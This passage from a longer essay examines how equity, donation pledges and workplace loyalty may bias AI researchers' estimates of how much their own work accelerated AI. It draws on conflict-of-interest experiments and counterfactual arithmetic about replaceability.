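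The threat of punishment can help too. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let some investors pay to have an adviser fined for bad advice. On a scale of 1 to 100, advisers were off by an average of 20 points with neither disclosure nor a threat of fines, 15 with disclosure alone (a difference that could easily be chance), and 10 with both. Experience may also matter. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that professional financial and medical advisers typically gave less biased advice when they had to disclose their conflicts of interest, perhaps because it reminded them to put their clients first. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another experiment with jars of coins, clients rated their advisers, but the ratings made advisers more honest only when there was no disclosure.

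Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that the favourable experiments mostly show disclosure deterring obvious lies. In these studies the advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, so advice outside it was plainly false. In medicine the best treatment is often uncertain, and a biased doctor can sincerely believe in the one that pays. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, so he has a stake as well. But readers can check the argument, and Church and Kuang concede much of it when they write that fines would be less effective where nobody can tell whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

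An estimate of an acceleration effect resembles the hard medical cases because the plausible range is wide and no one will ever learn the true figure. A researcher writing about work from five years ago also can't go back and avoid the conflict. So disclosure is unlikely to improve the estimate, and it might make the researcher feel free to argue harder. Disclosure could do more good if researchers knew when they joined a company that they would one day have to publish their holdings. Some might then refuse the equity, as many of Sah and Loewenstein's advisers refused the conflict.

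A disclosure helps readers fill in the list of stakes, but it isn't a reason to trust the author more. It may also make readers feel some pressure to accept the author's judgment. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because refusing would have looked like an accusation. In one, a man on a ferry offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery that paid less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it. The pressure is weaker when the adviser isn't present, so people reading a blog post at home should feel less of it. But AI safety is a small field, and readers may still feel some pressure because many of them will meet the author at conferences.

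### Donation pledges

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away much of their equity. According to one of them, the company matches donations 3 to 1 for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and 1 to 1 for later employees, on up to a quarter. Another employee wrote that they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity but had not yet had a chance to sell any.

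Suppose an early employee has $10 million of shares and pledges half to charity. A match adds $15 million, so charities get $20 million in total. If the match is also in shares and the price then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million rather than the $5 million they would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $10 million.

So a pledge reduces the selfish stake and creates a large charitable one that depends on the same share price. For someone who cares mainly about what the money can do for others, the total stake has risen from $10 million to $25 million. Researchers may also be less suspicious of the charitable motive in themselves. Few people would admit to themselves that they defended their employer to get a bigger house, but defending it to fund malaria nets or safety research could feel like a duty. Carlsmith said the chance to donate was one of his reasons for keeping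 the equity.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest pledges. Each has promised to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has repeated his promise many times and is on track to become one of the richest people in the world. A founder whose shares were worth $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. A pledge also doesn't reduce any power the person stands to gain or lose. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, and the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Fortune reports that they can give away the promised shares without losing that majority.

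A reader needs to know whether a pledge to donate is binding, how much the author keeps, when the money will be given, and who will receive it. A researcher who gives to AI safety organisations may be paying friends' salaries and gaining standing with the people who will judge whether the researcher did harm.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

As a more direct remedy, Adam Scholl (2024) suggests in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* that AI companies stop giving equity to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release, and pay them the same amount in cash. Nearly everyone at these companies, including these evaluators, gets a large part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. The evaluators could therefore lose huge sums by raising the alarm.

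Commenters disagreed about the cost of replacing equity with cash. One estimated that large AI companies pay mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000–900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for a thousand employees would cost roughly $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and replacing it for fifty people would cost about $30 million a year. A company would have to decide who counts as an evaluator, which another commenter thought it should do anyway.

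A deeper objection is that colleagues might stop listening to evaluators who are paid on separate terms. When an evaluator with equity says that the company must not release a model, everyone can see that the warning costs the evaluator money, whereas an evaluator without equity might look like an outsider sent to slow everyone down. The commenter who raised this still preferred cash, given how AI companies work. Another reply was that a company should act on a risk estimate because it is accurate, and that if the decision depends on how much the evaluator suffered, the company's procedures have already failed.

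Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would also make their later self-assessments easier to interpret. Ten years from now, an evaluator paid this way could write about the effects of the work with no shares to disclose. But the evaluator would still have been an employee, with a salary, a career and friends at the company.

### Giving up equity

What researchers say about money is very weak evidence of their motives, because a person who cares only about money can learn to give the right answer as easily as anyone else. Anthropic asks job candidates some version of how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. One applicant reported answering honestly that they would be unhappy, and said the interviewer did not seem to like it. Axios reports that some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

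Actions can be more informative. In signalling theory, the part of economics that studies how people make private facts about themselves believable, an act tells observers something only if it costs an insincere person more than a sincere one. The size of the benefit matters too. If *b* is what a person gains by being believed, the act separates the two types when

cost to the sincere person < *b* < cost to the insincere person

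Someone who says an AI company is dangerous might be able to give up $1 million of its shares. If they believe what they say, they may dislike owning the shares, and giving them up may feel like losing only $400,000. To someone who is pretending, it feels like losing the full $1 million. If being believed is worth $600,000 to either of them, only the sincere person will give up the shares. But if being believed brings a book contract and a speaking career worth $2 million, both will give them up, and observers won't be able to tell from this who is sincere.

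Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, is the best-known case. The company was asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. His refusal is still just as informative, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

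Any employee who refused to sign would have lost their shares, but only someone who wanted to criticise OpenAI stood to gain much. So Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he had serious concerns and wanted to be free to express them. He could have been seeking fame as a critic, but in April 2024 he had no assurance that anyone would pay attention. His refusal can't show that his concerns were correct, or that he formed them without motivated reasoning.

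Jacob Coxon's case is weaker in some respects. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he had worked there for four months, and none of his equity would vest until six. Kokotajlo risked wealth he already had, while Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned, as anyone does who leaves a job early. But his timing is informative, because if he had cared only about money and attention, he could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then published the same warning. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

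Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of his Anthropic shares, but he had other interests at stake. His post had more than 115 million views within days, which could help his career a great deal. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main rival.

### When a shareholder argues against the shares

Coxon is unlikely to have attacked Anthropic to help OpenAI. His warning was about everyone who builds AI, and if it led to limits on the whole industry, his OpenAI shares would lose value too. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, which he would be unlikely to say if he wanted its customers to leave. On balance, the shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, which makes his warning somewhat more credible than if he had owned nothing.

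The same point came up when people discussed Carlsmith's equity. Someone who warns of danger while holding shares is arguing against their own financial interest, so perhaps safety researchers should keep their equity. One reply was that this works better inside a company than outside it, because colleagues can see that the speaker would lose money along with them. Much of the public believes that AI companies talk about human extinction to make their products sound powerful, so it hears a shareholder's warning as advertising. Coxon evidently expected this, as he wrote in his resignation post that it was "not a marketing stunt".

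A researcher's equity can make an alarming self-assessment more credible, but it makes a reassuring one less credible. Most self-assessments are reassuring, so equity is usually a reason to trust them less.

### The stakes of critics and people who leave

Readers can list what critics stand to gain or lose in the same way. Habryka runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, the online forum where he and Christiano argued about ChatGPT. The nonprofit depends on donations, many of them from people who worry about AI, and Habryka is well known on the forum as a critic of the AI companies. Both give him a reason to estimate the speed-up as high. Readers should also ask whether Ngo still has shares in OpenAI, his former employer, as they should with Christiano.

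Some critics have a stake because of jobs they did not take. Someone who chose a nonprofit over an AI company job paying $850,000 a year may have given up several million dollars over five years, and would find it painful to conclude that the people who took those jobs did no harm. Critics at nonprofits may soon feel pressure in the opposite direction too. If Anthropic's employees donate as much as they have promised, some of that money will probably go to AI safety organisations, whose staff would then have a reason to criticise Anthropic less harshly.

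Leaving in protest gives people new stakes. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress, and its reputation depends on those forecasts. He also risked a lot by leaving, so he would be unhappy to learn that the danger was small. Former employees may also be tempted to exaggerate their own part in speeding up AI, because a warning gets more attention when it comes from someone who helped build the technology.

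In the dispute over ChatGPT, most of Christiano's stakes favoured a low estimate and most of Habryka's a high one, and their estimates do differ in that direction. The truth need not lie halfway between them, because one may have been influenced much more than the other, and we can't tell which from a list of their stakes.

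## How far a stake shifts honest judgment

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differ in the direction you would expect from their stakes, but the stakes may not be the reason, because people choose where to work. A researcher who already believes that safety work barely speeds up AI is more likely to join an AI company, and one who believes the opposite is more likely to stay outside and criticise. The same problem comes up with lawyers, whose predictions about their own cases tend to favour their clients, but who also choose which clients to represent. Isolating the effect of a stake requires assigning stakes at random.

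### One lawsuit seen from two sides

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues used a lawsuit to test how far a stake shifts honest judgment. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. The students knew that the other side had read the same file. Each student then predicted how much a judge who had read it had awarded, and earned a small reward for an accurate prediction. The economist David Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe a version in which the reward was a dollar for coming within $5,000.

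Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. They then repeated the experiment with 98 business students. Among pairs who got no special instructions, the plaintiff's prediction was about $21,800 higher than the defendant's on average. If both roles shifted predictions equally, each shifted them by about $10,900, which is more than a third of the judge's actual award of $30,560.

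The students seem to have believed their predictions. They had half an hour to settle out of court, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Their grades in a negotiation class depended on how much they had left. Pairs who never settled had differed by $41,800 in their predictions, compared with about $6,600 for pairs who settled. Optimism therefore left many of the students with less money to count toward their grades.

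In another version, some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, got broadly the same results when they repeated the experiment. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If people read the evidence and make an estimate before they have a side, that estimate may be harder to bias later.

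Almost every self-assessment comes from someone who already had a stake when they learned the evidence. A researcher who spent four years at an AI company learned about rival teams, customers and investors as an employee. Anything the researcher wrote about acceleration before taking the job is therefore worth looking up, since it is the closest thing to a judgment made before having a stake. Even then, the researcher may already have been hoping for the job.

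Babcock and Loewenstein's group also tested ways to reduce the bias. Telling students about it did nothing, because they expected the other side to show it and seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking them to write down the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

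The instructions for this exercise also mentioned that plaintiffs usually expect too much and defendants too little, so some students may have adjusted their predictions because they could tell what the experimenters wanted. But students had ignored a plain warning about the bias before, so the writing itself probably caused part of the change. The statement "I may be biased" in a self-assessment should therefore reassure readers very little. A serious list of reasons why the work might have sped up AI a lot is more reassuring, because making the list may have changed the author's mind.

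### Professionals and hired advisers

Students role-playing a lawsuit may be easier to sway than professionals. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. The researchers wrote five short cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgment. In one, a company pays $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million, then records the whole $212 million difference as an asset called goodwill. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had.

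Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

A shift of eight percentage points is small, but the auditors also had little at stake. The client was imaginary and paid nothing, and they never had to face anyone. They also had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and their current employer had recently hired all of them from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client who pays every year could well influence auditors more.

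The experiment doesn't show which group was right, and the auditors hired by the investor may have been too strict. Approval rates also varied much more between individual auditors, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, than between the two groups, which were eight points apart. Knowing who hired a particular auditor would therefore tell you little about whether that auditor was too lenient, just as knowing who employs a particular AI researcher tells you little about whether that researcher is too lenient.

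In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues had groups of four people negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first made recommendations that both the buyer and the seller could see. Then they wrote a valuation for the experimenters alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Afterwards they estimated how far their role had pushed their valuation up or down.

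| | First sale experiment | Second sale experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average private valuation by buyers' advisers | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Average private valuation by sellers' advisers | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap the advisers thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

So the advisers stayed partisan even when this could only cost them money. They knew that their roles had affected them, but they allowed for only about an eighth of the gap in the first experiment and a third in the second.

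The first sale experiment also compared three ways of paying advisers: a flat fee, a commission that depended on the price, and the hope of more business from the client. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients, although they gained nothing by it. This counts against Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, because an evaluator without equity still works for the company. But the experiment can't show that equity is harmless. Only 56 people played advisers, about nine for each combination of pay and side, and the commission was worth 50 cents for every $1 million on the price, far less than an employee with $2 million of shares has at stake.

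In the second sale experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some first chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Valuations leaned towards the client by about $1.4 million when the two had never met, compared with $3.5 million when they had. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is worrying for people who have shared an office for years.

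Another explanation Moore and colleagues mention is that the advisers wanted their private figures to match what they had already said in public. That would apply to AI researchers as well. A researcher may have spent years telling recruits and funders that safety work at a company is worthwhile before estimating its effects.

Experts who are supposed to be neutral can also lean towards whoever hires them. Courts use forensic psychologists to judge how dangerous a defendant is. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues gave such experts the same cases, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. *More Than a Feelin'* (Knutson and colleagues, 2015), an article about settling lawsuits, reports that the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave defendants higher risk scores. These experts were trained to assess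 risk and had a file on each defendant, whereas nobody is trained to assess how much a researcher's work sped up AI.

In the lawsuit and the two company sales, a role moved the average estimate by between a fifth and slightly more than a third in each direction, again assuming that both sides moved equally. A bias of that size would hardly matter for Christiano's estimate, because nobody's opinion of his work should change if he said four days but would have said six without a stake. But the students and advisers were estimating amounts within fairly narrow limits. The motorcyclist, for example, could only win between nothing and $100,000. Reasonable guesses about how much one researcher sped up AI might run from an hour to several months, so a stake could move the answer much further.

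### When researchers have more discretion

Evidence from medicine suggests that this leeway matters. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) collected 53 articles on whether medical studies favour a company's product more often when the company pays for them or their authors have a financial interest in the product. They expressed the answer as an odds ratio. If half of independent studies favour a drug (odds of 1 to 1), an odds ratio of 2 would mean that two-thirds of studies with a conflict of interest favour it (odds of 2 to 1).

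| Type of study | Odds ratio | Share favouring the company, if half of independent studies do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Analyses that pool earlier pooled analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Studies of whether a drug is worth its cost | 2.09 | 68% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, and researchers usually have to register their plan before they start. In an observational study, researchers don't assign the treatment. They choose which patients to compare, which differences between them to adjust for, and often which outcome to emphasise. Each choice can be defensible and still help the sponsor. Barrios and colleagues think randomised trials show less bias because the results depend less on the researchers' assumptions.

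The odds ratio of 22.4 for the observational studies is probably very imprecise. When Barrios and colleagues combined all four types of study, they gave more weight to the more precise results and got an overall odds ratio of 1.39. For the average to be that low, the observational studies can have carried at most about 3% of the weight. Their true ratio could be far below 22, though the cost studies, which also involve many assumptions, had a higher ratio than the trials too.

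These ratios reflect more than biased judgment. A company may pay for a study because it already has good reason to expect a favourable result, and it may leave unfavourable results unpublished. Neither requires anyone to reason badly. Researchers who think they sped AI up a lot can likewise choose not to write about it. If they do, published self-assessments would look too reassuring as a group even if every one were honest.

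Researchers assessing their own work have at least as much discretion as those running an observational study. They choose which years and effects to count and what to assume would have happened without the work. Fixing these choices before estimating anything would limit that discretion a little, though less than a registered plan does in a trial. Christiano at least stated some of his choices in his later footnote.

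### Economists judging their own employers

Central banks provide a closer parallel. After the 2008 financial crisis, several of them created money to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing that is meant to lower long-term interest rates and stimulate the economy. Measuring its effect requires estimating how the economy would have done without it, and some of the economists who make these estimates are employed by the banks that ran the policy. They are in much the same position as an AI safety researcher judging what would have happened without their laboratory's work, except that the economists would like the effect to be large and the researcher would like it to be small.

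In 2021, Brian Fabo and colleagues compared papers on quantitative easing that had a central-bank author with papers that did not. Barrios and colleagues report that every paper in the first group found a statistically significant effect on economic output, while only half of the others did. The average peak effect was 0.28 on a standardised scale in the central-bank papers, about two and a half times the average of 0.11 in the rest.

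These economists were not randomly assigned to their employers. Those who believe in the policy may be more likely to join a central bank, and central-bank staff may know more about how it works, so the outsiders could be the ones who are wrong. But both groups published technical papers with data and explicit models that other economists could check, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 2.5. Self-assessments in AI have almost no data to constrain them.

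Barrios and colleagues cite two similar findings. Estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the extra economic output from each extra dollar of public spending, are 33% larger in government-funded research than in unfunded research. These estimates are counterfactual too. In a panel of economic experts, those who had served on a company's board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that chief executives are typically paid more than they contribute.

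Habryka's estimate of how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI is roughly five times Christiano's. By comparison, the two sides differed by a factor of almost two in the lawsuit experiments and 2.5 in the research on quantitative easing. If the two men's positions accounted for a twofold gap, their different assumptions about investment could easily explain the remaining factor of 2.5. So bias could explain a good part of their disagreement without either of them being unreasonable, but it could also explain none of it. Critics can be biased too, since both plaintiffs and defendants misjudged the case in the lawsuit experiments.

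### People who bet their own money

When a group's stated beliefs suit its interests, outsiders often suspect that the group knows they are false. During the American housing boom of the 2000s, many people in finance earned large sums by bundling mortgages into bonds. After the crash, it was natural to think that they had expected it and carried on for the bonuses.

In a 2014 paper, the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested whether mid-level managers in mortgage securitization saw the housing crash coming, by looking up what those managers did with their own homes between 2004 and 2006. A manager who privately expected prices to collapse should have sold, or at least put off buying a bigger house. On average the managers did neither, and some groups bought especially aggressively. They seem to have believed in the boom, and they lost money on their own houses as well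 as at work.

Their purchases are better evidence of what they believed than interviews would have been. But the study can't show why they believed it. They may have talked themselves into it because of their pay, picked it up from colleagues, or gone into mortgage finance because they were already optimistic about housing.

AI researchers can't be tested in the same way, because no personal purchase depends on whether their past work sped AI up by three days or three months. Career choices come closest to such a test. A researcher who privately thought the effect was large and harmful would have a strong reason to stop doing that kind of work, so carrying on suggests that they believe what they say. But they may still be sincerely wrong, as the housing managers were.

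### Whether people can notice their own bias

The Anthropic employee who said that equity hardly affected their decisions gave reasons besides introspection. One was that someone driven by money would work much harder to reduce their taxes. Another was that their colleagues planned to give vastly larger sums to similar causes, so the employee thought they would have 99% as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no shares. The employee also thought that decisions such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity did.

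The point about taxes is the most useful, because it concerns behaviour that other people could in principle check. The point about colleagues' donations may be correct, but it is hardly reassuring, because it means the employee would want the company to succeed even without the shares. Moore and colleagues offer some support for the last point, since the advisers in their experiments leaned towards their clients however they were paid. They also suggest that people may notice the influence of money more easily than that of social pressure. If so, the employee could be right that equity matters less than friends and colleagues, and still underestimate their combined effect.

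The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Psychologists have proposed several causes. People may look inward for signs of bias and find none, because the process that biased them was unconscious. They may also assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be biased. And most people want to think they are fair. If the first explanation is right, the Anthropic employee might not have noticed even if equity had influenced them.

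Barrios and colleagues asked economists whether they had adequately disclosed their own conflicts of interest in the past. 78% said yes and another 17% said mostly. When asked the same about academic economists in general, 2% said yes and 43% said mostly. It is hard to believe that nearly all the respondents disclose properly when fewer than half think their colleagues mostly do. Some of the gap may be accurate, though, because economists who disclose everything may be more willing to answer a survey about disclosure, and a few offenders would be enough to stop someone from saying yes about the whole profession.

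People confuse bias with bribery. In 2004 Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, an old friend who had recently flown him to a duck hunt. Scalia replied that if people could reasonably think a justice "can be bought so cheap", the country was in deep trouble. But a justice can be biased without being bought. The advisers who sat beside a stranger for about an hour leaned towards that stranger's interests, though nobody paid them to.

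People who admit to being biased may still not correct for it. In the first sale experiment, advisers rated the bias in their private valuations at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (powerful), but greatly underestimated its size in dollars. In the second sale experiment, advisers could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all the valuations were that close. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a self-assessment is accurate. A researcher who says "I have tried to correct for my bias" has probably corrected too little, unless they can show their original estimate and how they changed it.

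### Accounts from inside AI laboratories

Some people inside the laboratories think their colleagues' judgment is badly affected. In August 2026 Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the way people at AI laboratories form beliefs about safety research is "extremely distorted". He thought people should take this into account when deciding where to work. When others asked for examples, he listed several:

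- Researchers have a reason to prefer work that makes models more capable or that can go into a product.
- If a safety method works on today's models, they have little reason to think hard about how it might fail on much stronger ones.
- They come to believe that it is good for their company to move faster and win, which he thought was especially common at Anthropic.
- They trust what they can observe over abstract arguments, though he thought critics outside could do with a little more of this.
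- They overestimate how much the laboratories know that others don't, and how irrelevant outside work is.

These distortions would push a self-assessment in different directions. Someone who believes that their company's success is good for the world will judge any acceleration less harshly, and may not look very hard for it. But someone who underrates outside work will also underrate the chance that another team would soon have found the same technique, which raises their estimate of how much their own work sped AI up. The effect of money or loyalty on an insider's judgment may be easier to predict than the effect of everything else they have absorbed at work.

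As evidence that working at a laboratory distorts judgment, Gao said that typical laboratory employees often underestimate how fast AI will improve and how alarming its failures will be, and he didn't think this was a coincidence. Predictions can be checked, so this is better evidence than a general impression. But Gao gave no figures, and as someone replied, many people outside the laboratories have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. To show that working at a laboratory is the cause, one would have to compare insiders' predictions with those of similarly informed outsiders.

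Another participant in the discussion quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warning Henry Kissinger about what happens to officials who gain access to secret intelligence. Ellsberg said that at first they think everyone without it is a fool. After two or three years they learn how limited and unreliable the secrets are, but by then they have stopped listening to anyone who lacks them. One person replied that the passage accurately described their own experience, and added that most lab employees haven't yet worked at their labs for two or three years.

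Ellsberg's warning applies to claims that others would soon have done the same work. Employees know when their own team had an idea and how hard it was to make it work, but they usually don't know how far rivals had got in private. Someone who says "I was there, and everyone was about to do it" may be judging several laboratories from inside knowledge of only one.

Gao thought outsiders' judgment was distorted too. He said that LessWrong's distortions run roughly in the opposite direction, although he considered it much closer to sane. Since he thought it very hard to find a place with little distortion, he advised spending time in both places and trying to correct for each one's distortions. One commenter distrusted this kind of reasoning because people can easily place themselves in the sensible middle by choosing which extremes to compare themselves with, and the truth may lie much nearer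 to one side.

In the same discussion, a commenter who agreed with Gao raised a more basic objection. They worried that the forum's readers were already keen to applaud his claim. The commenter said that outsiders cannot easily tell how distorted the laboratories are, and that laboratory employees could say almost the same about the forum, which would leave each side with its prior beliefs. The commenter guessed that the laboratories are much worse and that a reasonable newcomer with enough time to investigate would agree, but thought such an investigation would be very hard to do or to communicate.

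Gao's stakes make his account somewhat more believable, because he was criticising the industry that employs him, including his own colleagues. But many of his readers already distrusted the laboratories, so he could expect their approval. His account is good evidence that someone with direct experience sees a serious problem, though it doesn't show whether that problem would change an estimate of an acceleration effect by 10% or by a factor of ten.

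### The missing study

No one seems to have measured how AI researchers' stakes affect their judgments of how much their own work sped up AI. The available research only counts conflicts of interest. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined nearly 59,000 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether these authors reached different conclusions from other authors, but they suggested comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. They also noted that the field's main professional association does not require its conference papers to include conflict-of-interest statements.

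Experimenters could study how a stake shifts self-assessments without knowing the true acceleration effect. Babcock and Loewenstein's group could have measured the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates without learning what the judge had decided. Experimenters could give AI researchers the same file about a technique and its history, then tell half of them that they would have to defend the team that developed it and the other half that they would have to criticise that team. Each researcher would then privately estimate how many days the technique sped up AI. The experimenters could not pay for accuracy without knowing the true effect, but they would learn how far a role alone shifts such estimates.

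Equity would be harder to study, because nobody can assign millions of dollars of shares at random. Researchers could instead record their estimates before they join a company, while they hold unvested shares, and after they sell. If the estimates changed with their shareholdings and not with new evidence about AI, that would be a reason to suspect that the shares had biased them. The study would take years, and the researchers would have to agree to publish the results before seeing them.

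## Telling a sound counterfactual argument from an excuse

Until someone runs such a study, readers have to examine the reasoning in each self-assessment. Much of that reasoning usually rests on the claim that someone else would soon have done the same work. This claim is a very common excuse, but when it is true, it can reduce the acceleration a researcher caused from years to days.

### The arithmetic of replaceability

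Suppose a researcher invents a training technique that a rival team would have invented 12 months later. During those 12 months the technique makes the whole field progress 2% faster, and after that the field would have had it anyway. The direct effect is

0.02 × 365 days ≈ 7 days

So the researcher can truthfully say that a technique every laboratory now uses brought powerful AI forward by only about a week.

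This assumes that the early result changes nothing else. Suppose investors also spend more because of it, which makes progress another 5% faster, and that they would have done the same a year later because of the rival's result. The researcher has then brought that spending forward by a year. Suppose also that a large company enters the field because of the early result and would never have entered otherwise. Its work makes progress 3% faster until powerful AI arrives ten years later.

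| Effect of the early result | Extra speed | How long it lasts | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| the technique itself | 2% | 1 year | 7 days |
| investment brought forward | 5% | 1 year | 18 days |
| a new competitor | 3% | 10 years | 110 days |

The total is now about 135 days, although the technique is as replaceable as before. If the rival's result would have drawn in the same competitor a year later, the last effect falls to 11 days and the total to about 36. The researcher therefore has to show that someone else would soon have caused each of these effects, not just that someone else would have invented the technique. Christiano and Habryka disagreed on this point when they argued about whether ChatGPT had brought investment forward or added to it.

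The word "probably" can also hide a large effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival would have invented the technique after a year, and a 20% chance that nobody would have for ten years. The expected direct effect is

0.8 × 7.3 + 0.2 × 73 ≈ 20 days

About 70% of the expected effect comes from the unlikely case in which no one else would have done the work soon. A researcher who thinks "someone would probably have done it within a year" and writes down a week as the effect has left out most of it.

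If the rival team drops its own version and spends the year on something else that speeds up AI, the field gains that work too. Similarly, a safety researcher who takes a laboratory job that an ordinary engineer would have filled frees that engineer to speed up AI elsewhere.

### Who would have done it instead

A counterfactual argument is most convincing when the author names who would probably have produced the result instead, estimates roughly when, and points to work those people had done before the result became public. Work that rivals did afterwards is weaker evidence because they may have been copying.

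The claim that an idea was obvious is an even weaker argument. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano's post by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. The trick needed no special equipment, but a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models, knew about it for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training their models to do it. Conjecture suggests that useful ideas could go unused for a long time because few researchers were working at the cutting edge and, before ChatGPT, they were under little commercial pressure.

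It also matters whether the people who would otherwise have done the work are independent of the researcher making the argument. Christiano gave John Schulman as an example, but Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to commercial use. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

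If Schulman really would have done the work in Christiano's place, that is a good reason to lower the estimate of how much Christiano personally sped AI up. But it isn't much reason to lower the estimate for safety researchers as a group, because Schulman may be one of them.

### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture argues that replaceability is a dangerous excuse even when others would eventually have done the work. AI progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so a small early gain can grow into a large one, and lethal AI could arrive significantly sooner.

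This argument confuses a gap in capability with a gap in time. Suppose capabilities double every year, and a researcher raises them by 2% today. Ten years from now they will be 1,044 times today's level instead of 1,024 times, so the gap in capability has grown about a thousandfold. But the gap in time has not grown at all. At one doubling a year, the field needs

365 × log₂(1.02) ≈ 10 days

to improve by 2%, so it is ten days ahead at the start and still ten days ahead a decade later. The same holds for any growth curve on which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The lead in time grows if the early result also changes something else, for instance by bringing in a new competitor, and it shrinks if progress has to wait for things that arrive on their own schedule, such as better chips.

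Conjecture raises a second objection, which is harder to answer. If every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. A hundred researchers who each sped up the field by four days would together speed it up by more than a year, if the gains simply add. The total could be even larger if the people who would otherwise have done each researcher's work were among the same hundred.

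The best defence of a counterfactual argument is that researchers control only their own choices, so the difference one person made depends on what others would actually have done, even if they ought to have done something else. Christiano also thinks that each extra person working on AI at the same time adds less than the one before. If commercial engineers would have done the work anyway, safety researchers could have delayed it only a little, even if they had all refused to do it.

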